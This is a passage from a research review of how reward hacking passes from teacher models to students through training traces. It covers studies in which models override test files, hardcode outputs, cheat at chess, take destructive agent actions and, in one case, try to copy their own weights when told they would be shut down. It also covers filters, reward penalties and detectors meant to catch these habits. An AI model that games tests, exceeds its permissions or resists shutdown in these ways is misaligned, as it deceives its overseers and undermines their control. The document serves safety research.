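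The clean student could also have earned more reward by hacking. Its true reward of 0.78 means that it still failed roughly a fifth of its attempts, and overriding the test would have earned the reward on each of those. Reinforcement learning would have strengthened the hack if the student had tried it often enough, but it evidently did not.

The researchers ran this comparison on one student, which does not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack without training on any traces, so clean traces might not have prevented it from hacking. Removing the hacks also required the exact true reward. Countdown-Code provides this easily, but anyone building repository traces would have to rely on detectors that miss some hacks. The test also does not rule out a teacher's tendencies passing to a student through traces without visible hacks.

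### The teacher's hack and the student's

If students learn hacks by imitation, their hacks should look like their teacher's. Khalifa and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which trained on the traces before reinforcement learning, with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone.

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (traces, then RL) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (RL only) |
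|---|---|---|
| Puzzles hacked | 96.3% | 60.7% |
| Hacks that changed `test.py` | 100% | 0% |
| Hacks that changed the target in `solution.py` | 0% | 100% |
| Hacks that changed the input numbers | 0% | 6.8% |

Both columns use greedy decoding. The student trained on o4-mini's traces exploited the test, as o4-mini had often done. The other student instead changed the puzzle to one it could solve.

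The reasoning differs in the same way. In a printed trace, the 7-billion-parameter student writes short paragraphs under headings such as "Exploring Combinations for Target", a style that probably comes from o4-mini's summarised reasoning. The 3-billion-parameter student works through its sums one at a time, writes that the problem may contain an error, and changes the target to 175, which it wrongly calls the closest result it can reach.

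This suggests that the traces taught a particular hack as well as a general willingness to hack. But the two models differ in size, so some of the difference could come from the models themselves. A better experiment would be to train copies of the same student separately on traces in which the teacher overrides the test and traces in which it changes the target.

### How many hacks does it take?

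To see how the share of hacks affects students, Khalifa and colleagues built smaller training sets of 2,000 traces each. They replaced honest traces with hacks until hacks made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the set, and trained three small students on each set. The table gives the approximate hack rate at which each student levelled off during reinforcement learning.

| Student | 5% (100 hacks) | 10% and 20% (200 and 400 hacks) |
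|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

All three students started hacking later with the 5% set than with the others. The two Qwen students also ended with a lower hacking rate, while for Llama-3.2-3B the ratio affected only how quickly it started hacking. Raising the share of hacks above 10% seems to have made little difference to the students' final hacking rates.

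Because every set had the same size, the test rules out dataset size as an explanation, and the researchers conclude from this that the ratio is the cause. But the number of hacks rose with the ratio, from 100 to 200 to 400, so either could be the cause. If the number matters, adding honest traces to a collection will not help. Khalifa and colleagues cite earlier work on data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a training set) in which a fixed number of bad examples was enough to poison a model, whatever the size of the dataset.

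Their results for Llama-3.2-3B offer some evidence on this question. The full set contained about 187 hacks among 15,599 traces, and the student's hack rate stayed under 20%. The 5% set contained only 100 hacks, but the student's hack rate reached about 80%. This suggests that the share of hacks matters more than the number. However, the full set also had almost eight times as many traces. A student that solves more puzzles honestly gains less from hacking, so the extra honest traces may have reduced hacking by making the student better at the task.

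The results for Qwen2.5-3B point in the same direction. It hacked about 60% of puzzles after reinforcement learning alone, but only about 19% after SFT on the 5% set followed by reinforcement learning. Training on mostly honest traces may have reduced this student's hacking, even though 1 trace in 20 was a hack. However, one figure comes from a final evaluation and the other from the training curve, and the comparison doesn't include a student trained on 2,000 traces with no hacks.

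The 10% and 20% sets needed more hacks than the roughly 187 in the original traces, and Khalifa and colleagues do not explain where the rest came from. If they repeated existing traces, the students saw the same hacks more often rather than more kinds of hack, and real contamination at 20% could have a stronger effect than the study found.

### Stopping the habit during reinforcement learning

A builder who has already trained a student on contaminated traces can still act during reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues tried reducing the reward for hacks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

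$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the test passes and the solution is correct} \\ 1-p & \text{if the test passes and the solution is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the test fails} \end{cases}$$

Penalties $p$ of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 all brought hacking below 20%. Larger penalties worked better, and the true reward recovered and kept rising. Every hack in Countdown-Code involves tampering with a file, so comparing the files before and after is enough to catch it.

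Even with a penalty of 0.75, a hack earns 0.25, more than an honest failure does. The GRPO formula shows how such a penalty can work anyway. The table gives the advantage of a single hack in a group of eight attempts, excluding the formatting reward.

| Other seven attempts | No penalty | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fail | +2.65 | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| 1 honest solution, 6 failures | +1.73 | +0.90 | +0.28 |
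| 4 honest solutions, 3 failures | +0.77 | −0.13 | −0.59 |
| All honest solutions | 0 | −2.65 | −2.65 |

The penalty discourages hacking on puzzles that the student often solves. It has no effect on puzzles that the student never solves, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels any change of scale. The remaining hacks should therefore be concentrated on the hardest puzzles. A penalty of 1 would avoid this problem by giving a hack the same reward as a failure, and it could use the same file comparison.

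Instructions worked less well. Khalifa and colleagues added a warning to the prompt, prohibiting changes to the test file. This cut hacking faster than the penalties did, but it also made the model worse at solving the tasks honestly. The true reward fell to zero with strict wording and levelled off near 0.4 with milder wording. Of the methods they tried, removing the hacks before SFT worked best, and penalties were the best option once reinforcement learning had begun.

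### From puzzles to ordinary programming

Editing `test.py` would matter little if students did it only in one number game, so Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the habit spreads. They gave three of their students problems from HumanEval, a collection of short Python programming tasks. As in Countdown-Code, the students received a solution file and a test file. The test file contained up to three visible tests, and the researchers kept the rest hidden.

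OpenAI's GPT-5-nano was the judge and flagged any solution that copied values from the visible tests or returned a constant chosen to pass them. The rates below are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

- Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 4% before any of this training to 41% after SFT and reinforcement learning on Countdown-Code.
- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from 3% to 38%.
- Qwen3-8B was still at 3% after SFT but reached 17% after reinforcement learning.

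In one problem, the function should return the largest number below `n` that divides it evenly. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a function that always returns 1 and added a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass. On Countdown puzzles, the same student overrode the test itself, so it had carried over something broader than a single edit.

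Rates were lower on LeetCodeDataset, a harder set of programming problems, where 14% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions were hacks. Larger reward penalties reduced hacking on both benchmarks, down to 15% on HumanEval and 3% on LeetCodeDataset, although the researchers had applied the penalty only to Countdown puzzles.

These rates could rise even if a student did not hack more often. If training on number puzzles made the student worse at programming, fewer honest solutions would pass, and hacks would make up a larger share of the passing solutions. This is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the number of honest passes would have to fall by about 94% for the share to rise from 4% to 41% with the same number of hacks. But it could explain part of the increase, as could errors by GPT-5-nano, whose verdicts agreed only moderately with human labels in some cases.

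The traces may not cause the hacking in every case. The HumanEval comparison is between stages of training, not between clean and contaminated traces. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learns to hack from reinforcement learning alone, so its 41% hack rate might have been just as high without the traces. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is better evidence that traces cause hacking, because it hacked on Countdown puzzles only after training on contaminated traces.

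A Countdown hack takes one reply and the same edit works on every puzzle, while an agent working on a real repository may need dozens of steps, and a hack that works in one project may fail in the next. A student might therefore need many more examples to learn a useful hack from repository work. The students in these tests were also small, and they learned from summaries of o4-mini's reasoning, where the plan to hack may be clearer than in a long, messy original. But real trace collections could contain far more than 1.2% hacks. In NVIDIA's audit of open-weight models on public issues, agents tried to look up the fix in more than half of their attempts under the default prompt.

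### Training sets made only of hacks

Taylor, Chua and colleagues, in *School of Reward Hacks*, took the opposite approach and trained models only on hacks. Their dataset has 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 low-stakes tasks, such as writing a poem, an email or a simple function. In each dialogue, the user asks for something and describes how they will judge it, for example by running a few unit tests or counting polite phrases. The assistant then gives a poor answer that scores well. OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the dialogues, and a judge based on the same model filtered out harmful or dishonest ones.

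The researchers used SFT to train GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on this dataset, and trained control models on dialogues without hacks. The models trained on hacks scored above both baselines in all but two of the tests of reward-seeking. They also did things that were not in the training dialogues, such as writing reward functions that gave the maximum score when asked to write their own.

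One test put the model in a command-line environment with a chess game. To cheat, it had to read the code that ran the chess engine, find a weakness, and change the environment so that it appeared to have won. SFT made the model more inclined to cheat, and it tried to do so in 94% of games, including when nobody had suggested it. When the researchers explicitly told it to hack, it succeeded only 8% of the time, down from 27% before training. The control model got worse too, so Taylor and colleagues attribute the decline to training on single-turn dialogues.

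GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to hacking. It wrote fantasies about dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband, and tried to copy its own weights when told it would be shut down. It generally gave misaligned answers less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice, but it was more likely to try to copy its weights.

When Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on only the coding tasks in the training set, it did not develop the wider misbehaviour. They found that this required a broader mix of tasks, such as over-optimised poetry. A student that learns to hardcode test outputs from coding traces may therefore become a worse programmer without becoming hostile in general. But this is one result from short, simple tasks, and many developers mix coding traces with other data.

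### Learning to hack without being asked

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, studied exploits that were harder to find. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed checking program, and each problem also has a second checker that the exploits do not work on. The problem text contains a hint, written as a specification, log or error message, that a model could use to work out the flaw. One easy exploit is to insert a particular string as a comment. In a harder one, the submitted code alters the test inputs before the checker uses them to compute the expected outputs.

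Reinforcement learning on these same problems taught the Qwen3 models little hacking. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Even this gap overstated the hacking, because the flawed checker also accepted some buggy programs that weren't attempts to hack it.

This seems to conflict with Countdown-Code, where two small Qwen models discovered hacking without training on any traces. The tasks may explain the difference. A model that stumbles on one edit in Countdown-Code can reuse it on every later puzzle, but EleutherAI's problems require a model to recognise a different flaw in each type of problem, so a lucky hack helps less on the next task.

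The group then used SFT to train models for ten epochs on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, both succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B still hacked in about 25% of cases, while Qwen3-32B hacked in fewer than 5%.

After fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B was better at hacking but did not hack much more often unprompted. Reinforcement learning could still raise that rate. In Countdown-Code, Qwen3-8B also hacked very little after SFT, then hacked almost constantly after reinforcement learning. EleutherAI did not put its fine-tuned Qwen models through reinforcement learning, so nobody knows whether the 5% hacking rate would have grown.

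### What concentrated sets leave open

In a later experiment, EleutherAI measured how quickly a model learns to hack. The group fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on exploits alone, then tested how often it hacked problems with exploit types it had not trained on. Each training step used four examples. The second column assumes that the checkpoint numbers count steps.

| Checkpoint | Examples seen | Hack rate |
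|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.03% |
| 6 | 24 | 0.3% |
| 15 | 60 | 0.45% |
| 25 | 100 | 1.1% |
| 44 | 176 | 6.6% |
| 76 | 304 | 35% |
| 100 | 400 | 44% |
| 228 | 912 | 61% |

Two control models, one trained on ordinary benchmark data and the other on "misaligned" data without exploits, never hacked more than 10% of the time, so fine-tuning in general was not the cause.

In EleutherAI's experiment, a few hundred hacks were enough to make the model hack more than a third of the time. Each student in Countdown-Code saw a similar number, roughly 187 hacks repeated five times, or about 935 in all, but these students hardly ever hacked after SFT. The obvious difference is that they also saw about 80 honest traces for every hack. The comparison is rough, because the models, tasks and training settings differed too, and the hints in EleutherAI's problems made hacking easier. But it suggests that results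 from a training set made entirely of hacks can't simply be scaled down to predict the effect of a set with 1% hacks.

A student trained only on hacks can reduce its loss by always hacking, without learning when to hack. When 1 trace in 80 is a hack, the student has to learn to work honestly most of the time and hack occasionally in particular circumstances, which in o4-mini's traces were failed attempts to find a solution. A student that learns this pattern will seem honest on tasks it can do and hack when it gets stuck, which is also when a hack earns the largest advantage in reinforcement learning.

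The prompts in the concentrated sets are also unusual. Users in *School of Reward Hacks* explain how they will score the answer, and EleutherAI's problems hint at the flaw. A student may partly learn to act on such cues, which ordinary coding tasks rarely contain. Taylor and colleagues found that both the hacking and the wider misbehaviour persisted when they diluted their dataset heavily with ordinary dialogues. This makes it more plausible that a small share of hacks can affect a student's behaviour without any reinforcement learning, but the prompts for those hacks still stated the scoring rule.

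### Finding a rare habit before it grows

A contaminated student can look honest after SFT, so a developer would want to detect the hacking habit before starting reinforcement learning. Ordinary testing needs very many attempts to do this. At the 0.03% hack rate of EleutherAI's first checkpoint, a test with 1,000 attempts would find no hacks about three times out of four.

EleutherAI tried to estimate such low rates with importance sampling, a statistical method for measuring rare events. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model, called the donor, to give hacked solutions without any reasoning. They then let the donor reason before answering and took the opening words of its reasoning. The model under study continued from those words, and the researchers recorded whether it hacked. For a single problem, the estimate is

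$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i \, \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of attempts, $y_i$ is the borrowed opening of attempt $i$, and $E_i$ is 1 if the attempt ends in a hack and 0 otherwise. The model under study writes that opening with probability $p(y_i)$, and the donor, the source of the openings, writes it with probability $q(y_i)$. If the donor writes an opening once in 100 attempts and the model would write it once in 100,000, a hack that follows counts as one thousandth of a hack.

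The estimates were far too low early in training. At the first checkpoint, the method gave a rate of about 3 in a billion, when the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000. The trend over the first few checkpoints was more useful, and perfectly separated the cases where the hack rate later passed 10% from those where it did not. But there were only 16 cases, and the task was mostly to tell a model trained on exploits from models that were not. EleutherAI considers this much easier than predicting what will happen in a real reinforcement learning run.

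The estimates failed because the model's first hacks did not look deliberate. The researchers searched the reasoning behind successful hacks for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such words in 62.5% of the 56 hacks at checkpoint 15, but in only 16.7% of the 192 hacks at checkpoint 44. The borrowed openings all steered the model towards deliberate hacking, so the estimates missed the more common route, in which ordinary reasoning led to code that exploited the checker. A developer who searched a student's reasoning for signs of intent would also miss most of these early hacks.

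## Students trained only on traces with honest final answers

A student model can still learn to hack after every hack is removed from its training set. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained GPT-4o-mini on 146 solutions that contained no hacks, and the model then hacked more often than before. GPT-4o-mini had written those solutions itself after being told to pass the tests at any cost, and the researchers deleted that instruction before training.

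The most likely explanation is that the model learned to reason about satisfying the tests, because filtering on final answers does not remove that reasoning from the traces. Statistical patterns that no reader would notice may also have contributed. Later studies show that such patterns can transmit other unwanted behaviors, mainly between copies of the same model, but none tested special-casing.

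### A perfect filter and a missing instruction

Each coding problem in the experiment came with its test cases in the prompt, and one of the tests was wrong. For example, one problem asked for the smallest of three integers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A solution could pass every test only by special-casing the wrong one. Selecting solutions by their test results would therefore have kept the hacks and discarded the honest work, so the researchers selected for honesty directly:

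1. They gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's request) telling it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its code, or it would get no reward. A language-model judge found hacks in 28% of its solutions.
2. They sampled ten solutions to each problem, removed the hacks, and picked one of the remaining solutions at random. If all ten were hacks, they dropped the problem.
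3. They checked the selected solutions by hand and removed the few hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 honest solutions.
4. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these solutions, including the reasoning before the code, with the system prompt removed.

They call the last step "re-contextualization" because the model learns to give the same response in a different context. They then tested the model on new problems from the same source, with and without the instruction to hack.

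The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original GPT-4o-mini. As a control, the researchers trained another copy on its own honest solutions but left the instruction in place. That copy hacked less often than the original.

To see why the instruction matters, let $p(y \mid x, s)$ be the probability that the model writes response $y$ to problem $x$ under system prompt $s$. After filtering, the training responses follow the distribution

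$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x, s)\, h(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, s)\, h(y')}$$

where $h(y)$ is 1 for an honest solution and 0 for a hack. The control moves $p(y \mid x, s)$ towards $q$. These two distributions differ only in that $q$ has no hacks, so training mainly teaches the model to stop hacking. Re-contextualized training instead moves $p(y \mid x)$, the model's behaviour without the instruction, towards $q$. It also removes hacks, but it teaches the model to reason as if someone had told it to pass the tests at any cost.

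A model that matched $q$ perfectly would never hack, with or without the instruction. The increase must therefore come from how GPT-4o-mini generalised from a small set of examples. Longer training might eventually reverse it, as one reader of the post suggested.

### Reasoning about a hack without writing one

The 146 final answers were honest, but the deleted instruction often influenced the reasoning. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the traces, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and identified one of them as wrong in 20%.

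In the trace for the smallest-of-three problem, GPT-4o-mini points out the wrong test and writes that it "could build a simple conditional structure to work around the incorrect expectations". It then opts to write the correct logic first, and its code simply returns the minimum. In another trace, the task is to find the largest of three numbers. The model writes that it will return the first argument in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but its code returns the true maximum, so a filter that checks only the code would pass both traces.

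Most traces were less suspicious. Azarbal looked at ten chosen at random and considered two of them suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.

SFT weights all tokens equally, and many of these problems need only a line or two of code after several paragraphs of reasoning, so most of the training signal concerns how to think about the problem.

This could increase hacking. As an invented example, suppose a model thinks about satisfying the tests in 10% of its attempts and hacks in half of those, for a hack rate of 5%. After training on honest solutions, it hacks in only 30% of the attempts in which it thinks this way, but it now thinks this way in 30% of all attempts, so its hack rate rises to 9%.

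The same training could reduce hacking in a model that already hacks a lot. If the model thinks about satisfying the tests in 80% of attempts and hacks in half of those, its hack rate is 40%. After training on traces in which such thoughts are less common, it might think about satisfying the tests in 50% of attempts and hack in 30% of those, for a hack rate of 15%.

Azarbal and colleagues found this pattern when they trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. Re-contextualized training increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already had high hack rates. Each model hacked more than a copy trained on the same solutions with the instruction left in.

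### Signals that no reader would notice

The other possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from a teacher's outputs even though the outputs have no visible connection to the trait. In the original demonstration, a model with a system prompt about loving owls generated sequences of numbers. Another copy of the model, trained on the numbers without the prompt, became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

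Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, measure this kind of signal with what they call a preference gap. For a response $r$ to a prompt $p$, the gap according to model $M$ is

$$G_M = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{P_M(r \mid p, b)}{P_M(r \mid p, n_k)}$$

Here $b$ is the system prompt that gives the teacher the trait, and $n_1, \dots, n_K$ are neutral system prompts. The gap is positive if the response is more likely under the biased prompt than under the neutral ones. Its average over the teacher's own biased outputs is the mean Kullback–Leibler divergence between the biased and neutral distributions, which is never negative. So text written under an instruction carries some evidence of that instruction on average, at least when measured with the probabilities of the model that wrote it.

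Azarbal and colleagues used the same procedure with an instruction to hack. Their filter removed the hacks, which were the clearest evidence of the instruction, so the mathematical guarantee no longer strictly applies. But the remaining responses could still contain many small differences in wording that GPT-4o-mini associates with the instruction.

The preference gap includes both readable evidence, such as a promise to pass every test, and word choices that mean nothing to a human. The two explanations differ in which students can learn from the evidence. Any competent language model can learn to imitate a stated intention to pass the tests, while a hidden pattern in word choice mostly affects students built on the teacher's own base model.

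The results for the other OpenAI models show that the effect was probably not just subliminal. However, the effect was largest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the solutions, so a hidden signal could have contributed there. The comparison cannot show how much, because all the models are from OpenAI and may be more closely related than models from different families.

Three further experiments would help to separate the explanations:

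| Experiment | Expected result if students copy the reasoning | Expected result if the signal is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the code without the reasoning | Hacking rises little or not at all | Hacking could still rise in the teacher's own model |
| Remove traces that mention the tests | Hacking rises much less | Hacking still rises in the teacher's own model |
| Train a student from another company's model | Hacking still rises | Hacking rises little or not at all |

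Azarbal predicted that in a version of the second experiment where selection halved the share of traces that mention the tests, the effect would shrink by about 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models. Those guesses imply that she expected reasoning to explain more of the effect in the other models.

### Objections to the experiment

The judge could have missed some hacks and left them in the training set. Azarbal replied that the set was small enough to inspect much of it by hand. She had also searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test", and looked more closely at the solutions this turned up. She found two or three special-cased solutions through these checks and removed them.

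One or two remaining hacks would have been a contamination ratio of 1% to 2%, similar to Countdown-Code's. But its students hardly ever hacked until reinforcement learning, whereas GPT-4o-mini hacked more right after SFT, so the remaining hacks are unlikely to explain the result. The effect had also first appeared in a multiple-choice version, in which the model reasoned about a problem and then chose between an honest program and a special-cased one, so no judge was needed to identify the hacks.

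Another objection is that filtering out hacks could leave mostly problems on which hacking is awkward. The model might then learn to talk about hacking on problems where it seldom hacks, and carry this talk over to the others. Sampling ten solutions per problem reduces this risk, because a problem drops out only if all ten are hacks. At a uniform hack rate of 28%, this would happen about three times in a million. Even a problem that the model hacks 80% of the time would remain about nine times out of ten.

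No student was trained on code alone, which is a more serious gap because nobody can say how much of the effect depends on the reasoning without that comparison. Azarbal agreed that training such a student would be valuable, as would rewriting the reasoning before training.

Readers also disputed the post's claim that re-contextualized training on honest solutions produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. The ordinary training kept the instruction to hack in the prompt, so a model can learn to hack when told to without becoming much more likely to hack otherwise. The fairer comparison is with the model trained on hacks without the instruction, which hacked the most. The claim therefore overstates how harmful the honest traces were.

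Turner took the result as support for his view that training strengthens the computations that lead to an answer, not just the answer. Another reader pointed out that the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The reasoning was part of the training text, so it is unsurprising that the model learned to write similar reasoning. Training could teach this without strengthening the internal process that originally produced the reasoning.

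Training a model on outputs it wrote with a prompt, so that it behaves as if it still had that prompt, is also an established technique. Surprisingly, it worked even after the researchers had removed every example of the behaviour the prompt asked for.

### Agents that learned to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a student model can inherit an agent's habits from filtered traces. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 150 tasks in which deletion was the right response, such as dealing with an account that posts spam. This teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as listing directories or writing reports.

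The researchers discarded every plan that contained a word such as "delete", "purge" or "wipe", or that named a destructive tool. They then trained a fresh copy of the same Llama model on the remaining plans. The prompts still listed the destructive tools, but none of these plans was supposed to use them.

They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual login activity, and recorded whether its first substantive action was destructive or reversible. Across three training runs and 1,500 trials, the student chose a destructive action 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

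Two controls help explain this difference. One student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other learned from a format-matched teacher, trained on the same 150 tasks in the same style but with a reversible action in place of each deletion.

| Model | Destructive action first, single plan | Destructive action first, several turns | Episodes that destroyed something, several turns |
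|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the single-plan test, even the random-task student became much more destructive. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the teachers' style. The deletion teacher's plans were about 9 to 14 words long and usually contained one tool call, while the original model's were about 65 words long and contained three or four. A student that learns to commit to one action immediately will sometimes choose a destructive one.

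The multi-turn test let agents look up a file or a policy before acting. Both control students then chose a destructive action first about 5% of the time, but the deletion teacher's student still did so 24.9% of the time. This 20-point gap is the best evidence that the student learned the habit itself despite the filtering.

The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the three training runs gave such different results:

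| Plans left after filtering, out of 400 | Student's destructive rate, single plan |
|---|---|
| 64 | 59.8% |
| 127 | 37.8% |
| 245 | 8.8% |

The student that trained on the fewest plans was the most destructive. One possible reason is that the filter removed some tasks entirely, leaving between 22 and 52 of the original 60, and the selection of remaining tasks could carry information that no single plan contains. A filter for test hacks could have a similar effect by removing most of the traces for tasks with faulty tests. But the filter also removes more plans from a teacher with a stronger deletion habit, which would produce the same pattern. The filter removed little from the plans of larger Qwen teachers (14 and 32 billion parameters), and their students still became more destructive.

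A language-model auditor checked 1,200 of the filtered plans and found one more to remove, a call to purge some records. Retraining without that plan raised the least destructive student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%. Removing a destructive example should not make a student more destructive, so most of this change is probably random variation between runs.

The researchers could not find how the habit passed from teacher to student. The deletion teacher's remaining plans used somewhat less consequential actions than the format-matched teacher's, so a student that copied only the visible choices should have become more cautious.

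The study also leaves it unclear whether students inherit habits that appear only in certain conditions, such as test hacks, which often appear when a model gets stuck. Dang and colleagues trained another teacher to be destructive only when a trigger phrase was present. Its students did not inherit the habit, but that teacher had learned its own rule less firmly.

### Transfer between model families

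Many trace collections use a teacher from one model family to train students from another. Hidden signals matter less for those collections if they transmit habits only between copies of one model.

Dang and colleagues tested one such pair. A Qwen student trained on the Llama teacher's filtered plans chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of trials, up from 16.2% for the original Qwen model. This is weak evidence that the habit spread between model families, because one of the three students was less destructive than the original model and both controls used Llama students. The change in style alone had raised a Llama student's rate by 15 points, more than Qwen's increase of 9.3 points.

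In a larger comparison, Liu and colleagues found that transfer mostly disappears when the teacher and student come from different model families. They used system prompts to make Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers prefer owls or tend to give malicious answers. Each teacher wrote 40,000 number sequences. The student trained on the 10,000 with the largest preference gaps, as measured on the student itself, which should have favoured transfer.

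| Teacher and student | Students' owl preference | Students' malicious answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both Qwen | 10.4% | 45.2% |
| Both Llama | 6.8% | 0.8% |
| Both Gemma | 29.3% | 8.2% |
| Different families (range over six pairs) | 0.8–2.1% | 0–0.8% |

The original Qwen and Llama models named the owl about 1% of the time, and students of teachers from other families barely moved from that rate. Transfer is unreliable even within a family. The Llama students hardly ever gave malicious answers, whichever teacher they had.

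Neither Dang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested special-casing. Their results show that a habit can spread through data that does not display it, but not how often a student would learn to hardcode test outputs this way.

### Cheating at chess after training on numbers

In the experiment closest to test hacking, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) had Qwen3.6-27B play chess against an engine in an environment where it could win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board position. They made a teacher by adding a fixed vector, chosen to encourage cheating, to the model's internal activations. The teacher tried to cheat in almost every game and won 90.6% of them.

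The teacher then continued 100,000 lists of numbers, and the researchers trained three students on its answers, which contained only numbers and separators. The students tried to cheat in 62.5%, 62.5% and 50.0% of games (58.3% on average), compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unaltered teachers, or of teachers with random vectors added, cheated no more often than the original model.

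Overwriting the board is much like overriding a test, since both change what decides success. But these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens at each position, while ordinary SFT trains the student only on the token the teacher chose. Developers who buy traces from a closed model often get only the chosen tokens.

Other experiments by Dubiński and colleagues show how much access to the teacher's probabilities can matter. They trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name, then trained students on number sequences it generated. Students trained with the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and never on other prompts. A student trained on the numbers alone needed 4.5 million sequences and reached at most 17.0%. Unlike the students in Dang and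 colleagues' trigger experiment, these students partly picked up the conditional habit.

Training on ordinary text was enough to improve a skill the model already had. A Qwen student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1% after it trained on 11,000 answers that a Qwen teacher, which was good at counting, gave to unrelated questions. A Nemotron student trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, almost the same as a control student at 9.3%.

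### Teachers that nobody told to hack

Training on the clean set in Countdown-Code had the opposite result, with hacking near zero even after reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues had not told o4-mini to hack, so its honest traces probably contained less reasoning about beating the test. Their Qwen student also came from a different model family than o4-mini, which makes a hidden signal less likely to carry over.

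*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) found that retraining a model on its own outputs can also reduce hacking. Africa and Mani fine-tuned open-weight models on examples of reward hacking, then trained them again on their own outputs. Hacking fell in about 80% of runs with two of the methods, one in which the model revised its own draft and one in which a ranking model chose among several outputs. Much of the fall seems to come from training on the model's own outputs, whether or not anything selected the better ones. These models already hacked before retraining, as GPT-4.1 did in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment. Africa and Mani also tried to include subliminal learning but dropped it because they could not produce it reliably across models and datasets.

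Azarbal and colleagues think their mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack today. Few developers would tell a teacher to special-case its code and then hide the instruction from the student. A developer might more plausibly give a milder instruction, such as to keep working until every test passes, and then replace that prompt with a shorter one before training. The student would learn to focus on passing tests by default, even if every final patch were honest. It is unknown how strong this effect would be, since the experiment used an explicit instruction to hack.

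## Filters and training methods that go beyond the test result

Some builders of open trace collections search their traces for hacks, while others keep every trace that passes its tests. In published comparisons, stricter filtering usually changes a student's benchmark score by only a point or two, and in one collection it lowered the score. These scores can't show whether the student inherited hacks, because a successful hack counts as a pass.

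Detectors that compare files find edited tests and hardcoded outputs fairly reliably, but language-model judges miss many subtler hacks. Builders can also keep a flawed trace and change what the student learns from it, either by masking or correcting the bad steps or by rewriting the prompt so that it asks for the hack.

### What open collections filter out

*SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-Coder-480B as the teacher and found that it sometimes read later commits instead of working out the fix. For tasks from real pull requests, the researchers removed every commit and log message dated after the issue. For tasks made by inserting bugs into working code, the earlier history contained the answer, so they deleted the entire history and left a single snapshot.

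After this cleaning, the share of valid traces fell from 31% to 30%, and the average attempt grew from 61.8 to 62.5 turns. The comparison covered only 100 tasks, so the drop could be a single trace. The comparison is also a poor measure of how often the teacher had read the history, because a teacher may still solve a task after losing access to the answer, as Jain found at Cursor.

Cleaning the history doesn't stop the teacher from looking for the fix, so a student may still train on unsuccessful searches.

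Tao and colleagues also dropped low-quality passing traces, such as those that modified the tests, which reduced the set from about 14,600 to 14,100. They then added about 4,000 traces in which the teacher found the right files but failed to fix the bug.

*OPEN-SWE-TRACES* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) filters more strictly for hacks but less strictly for success. This NVIDIA collection contains 207,489 traces that MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B generated in nine programming languages. It excludes traces that changed the test suite or produced an empty patch, as well as those that reached the turn limit, even if the patch was correct.

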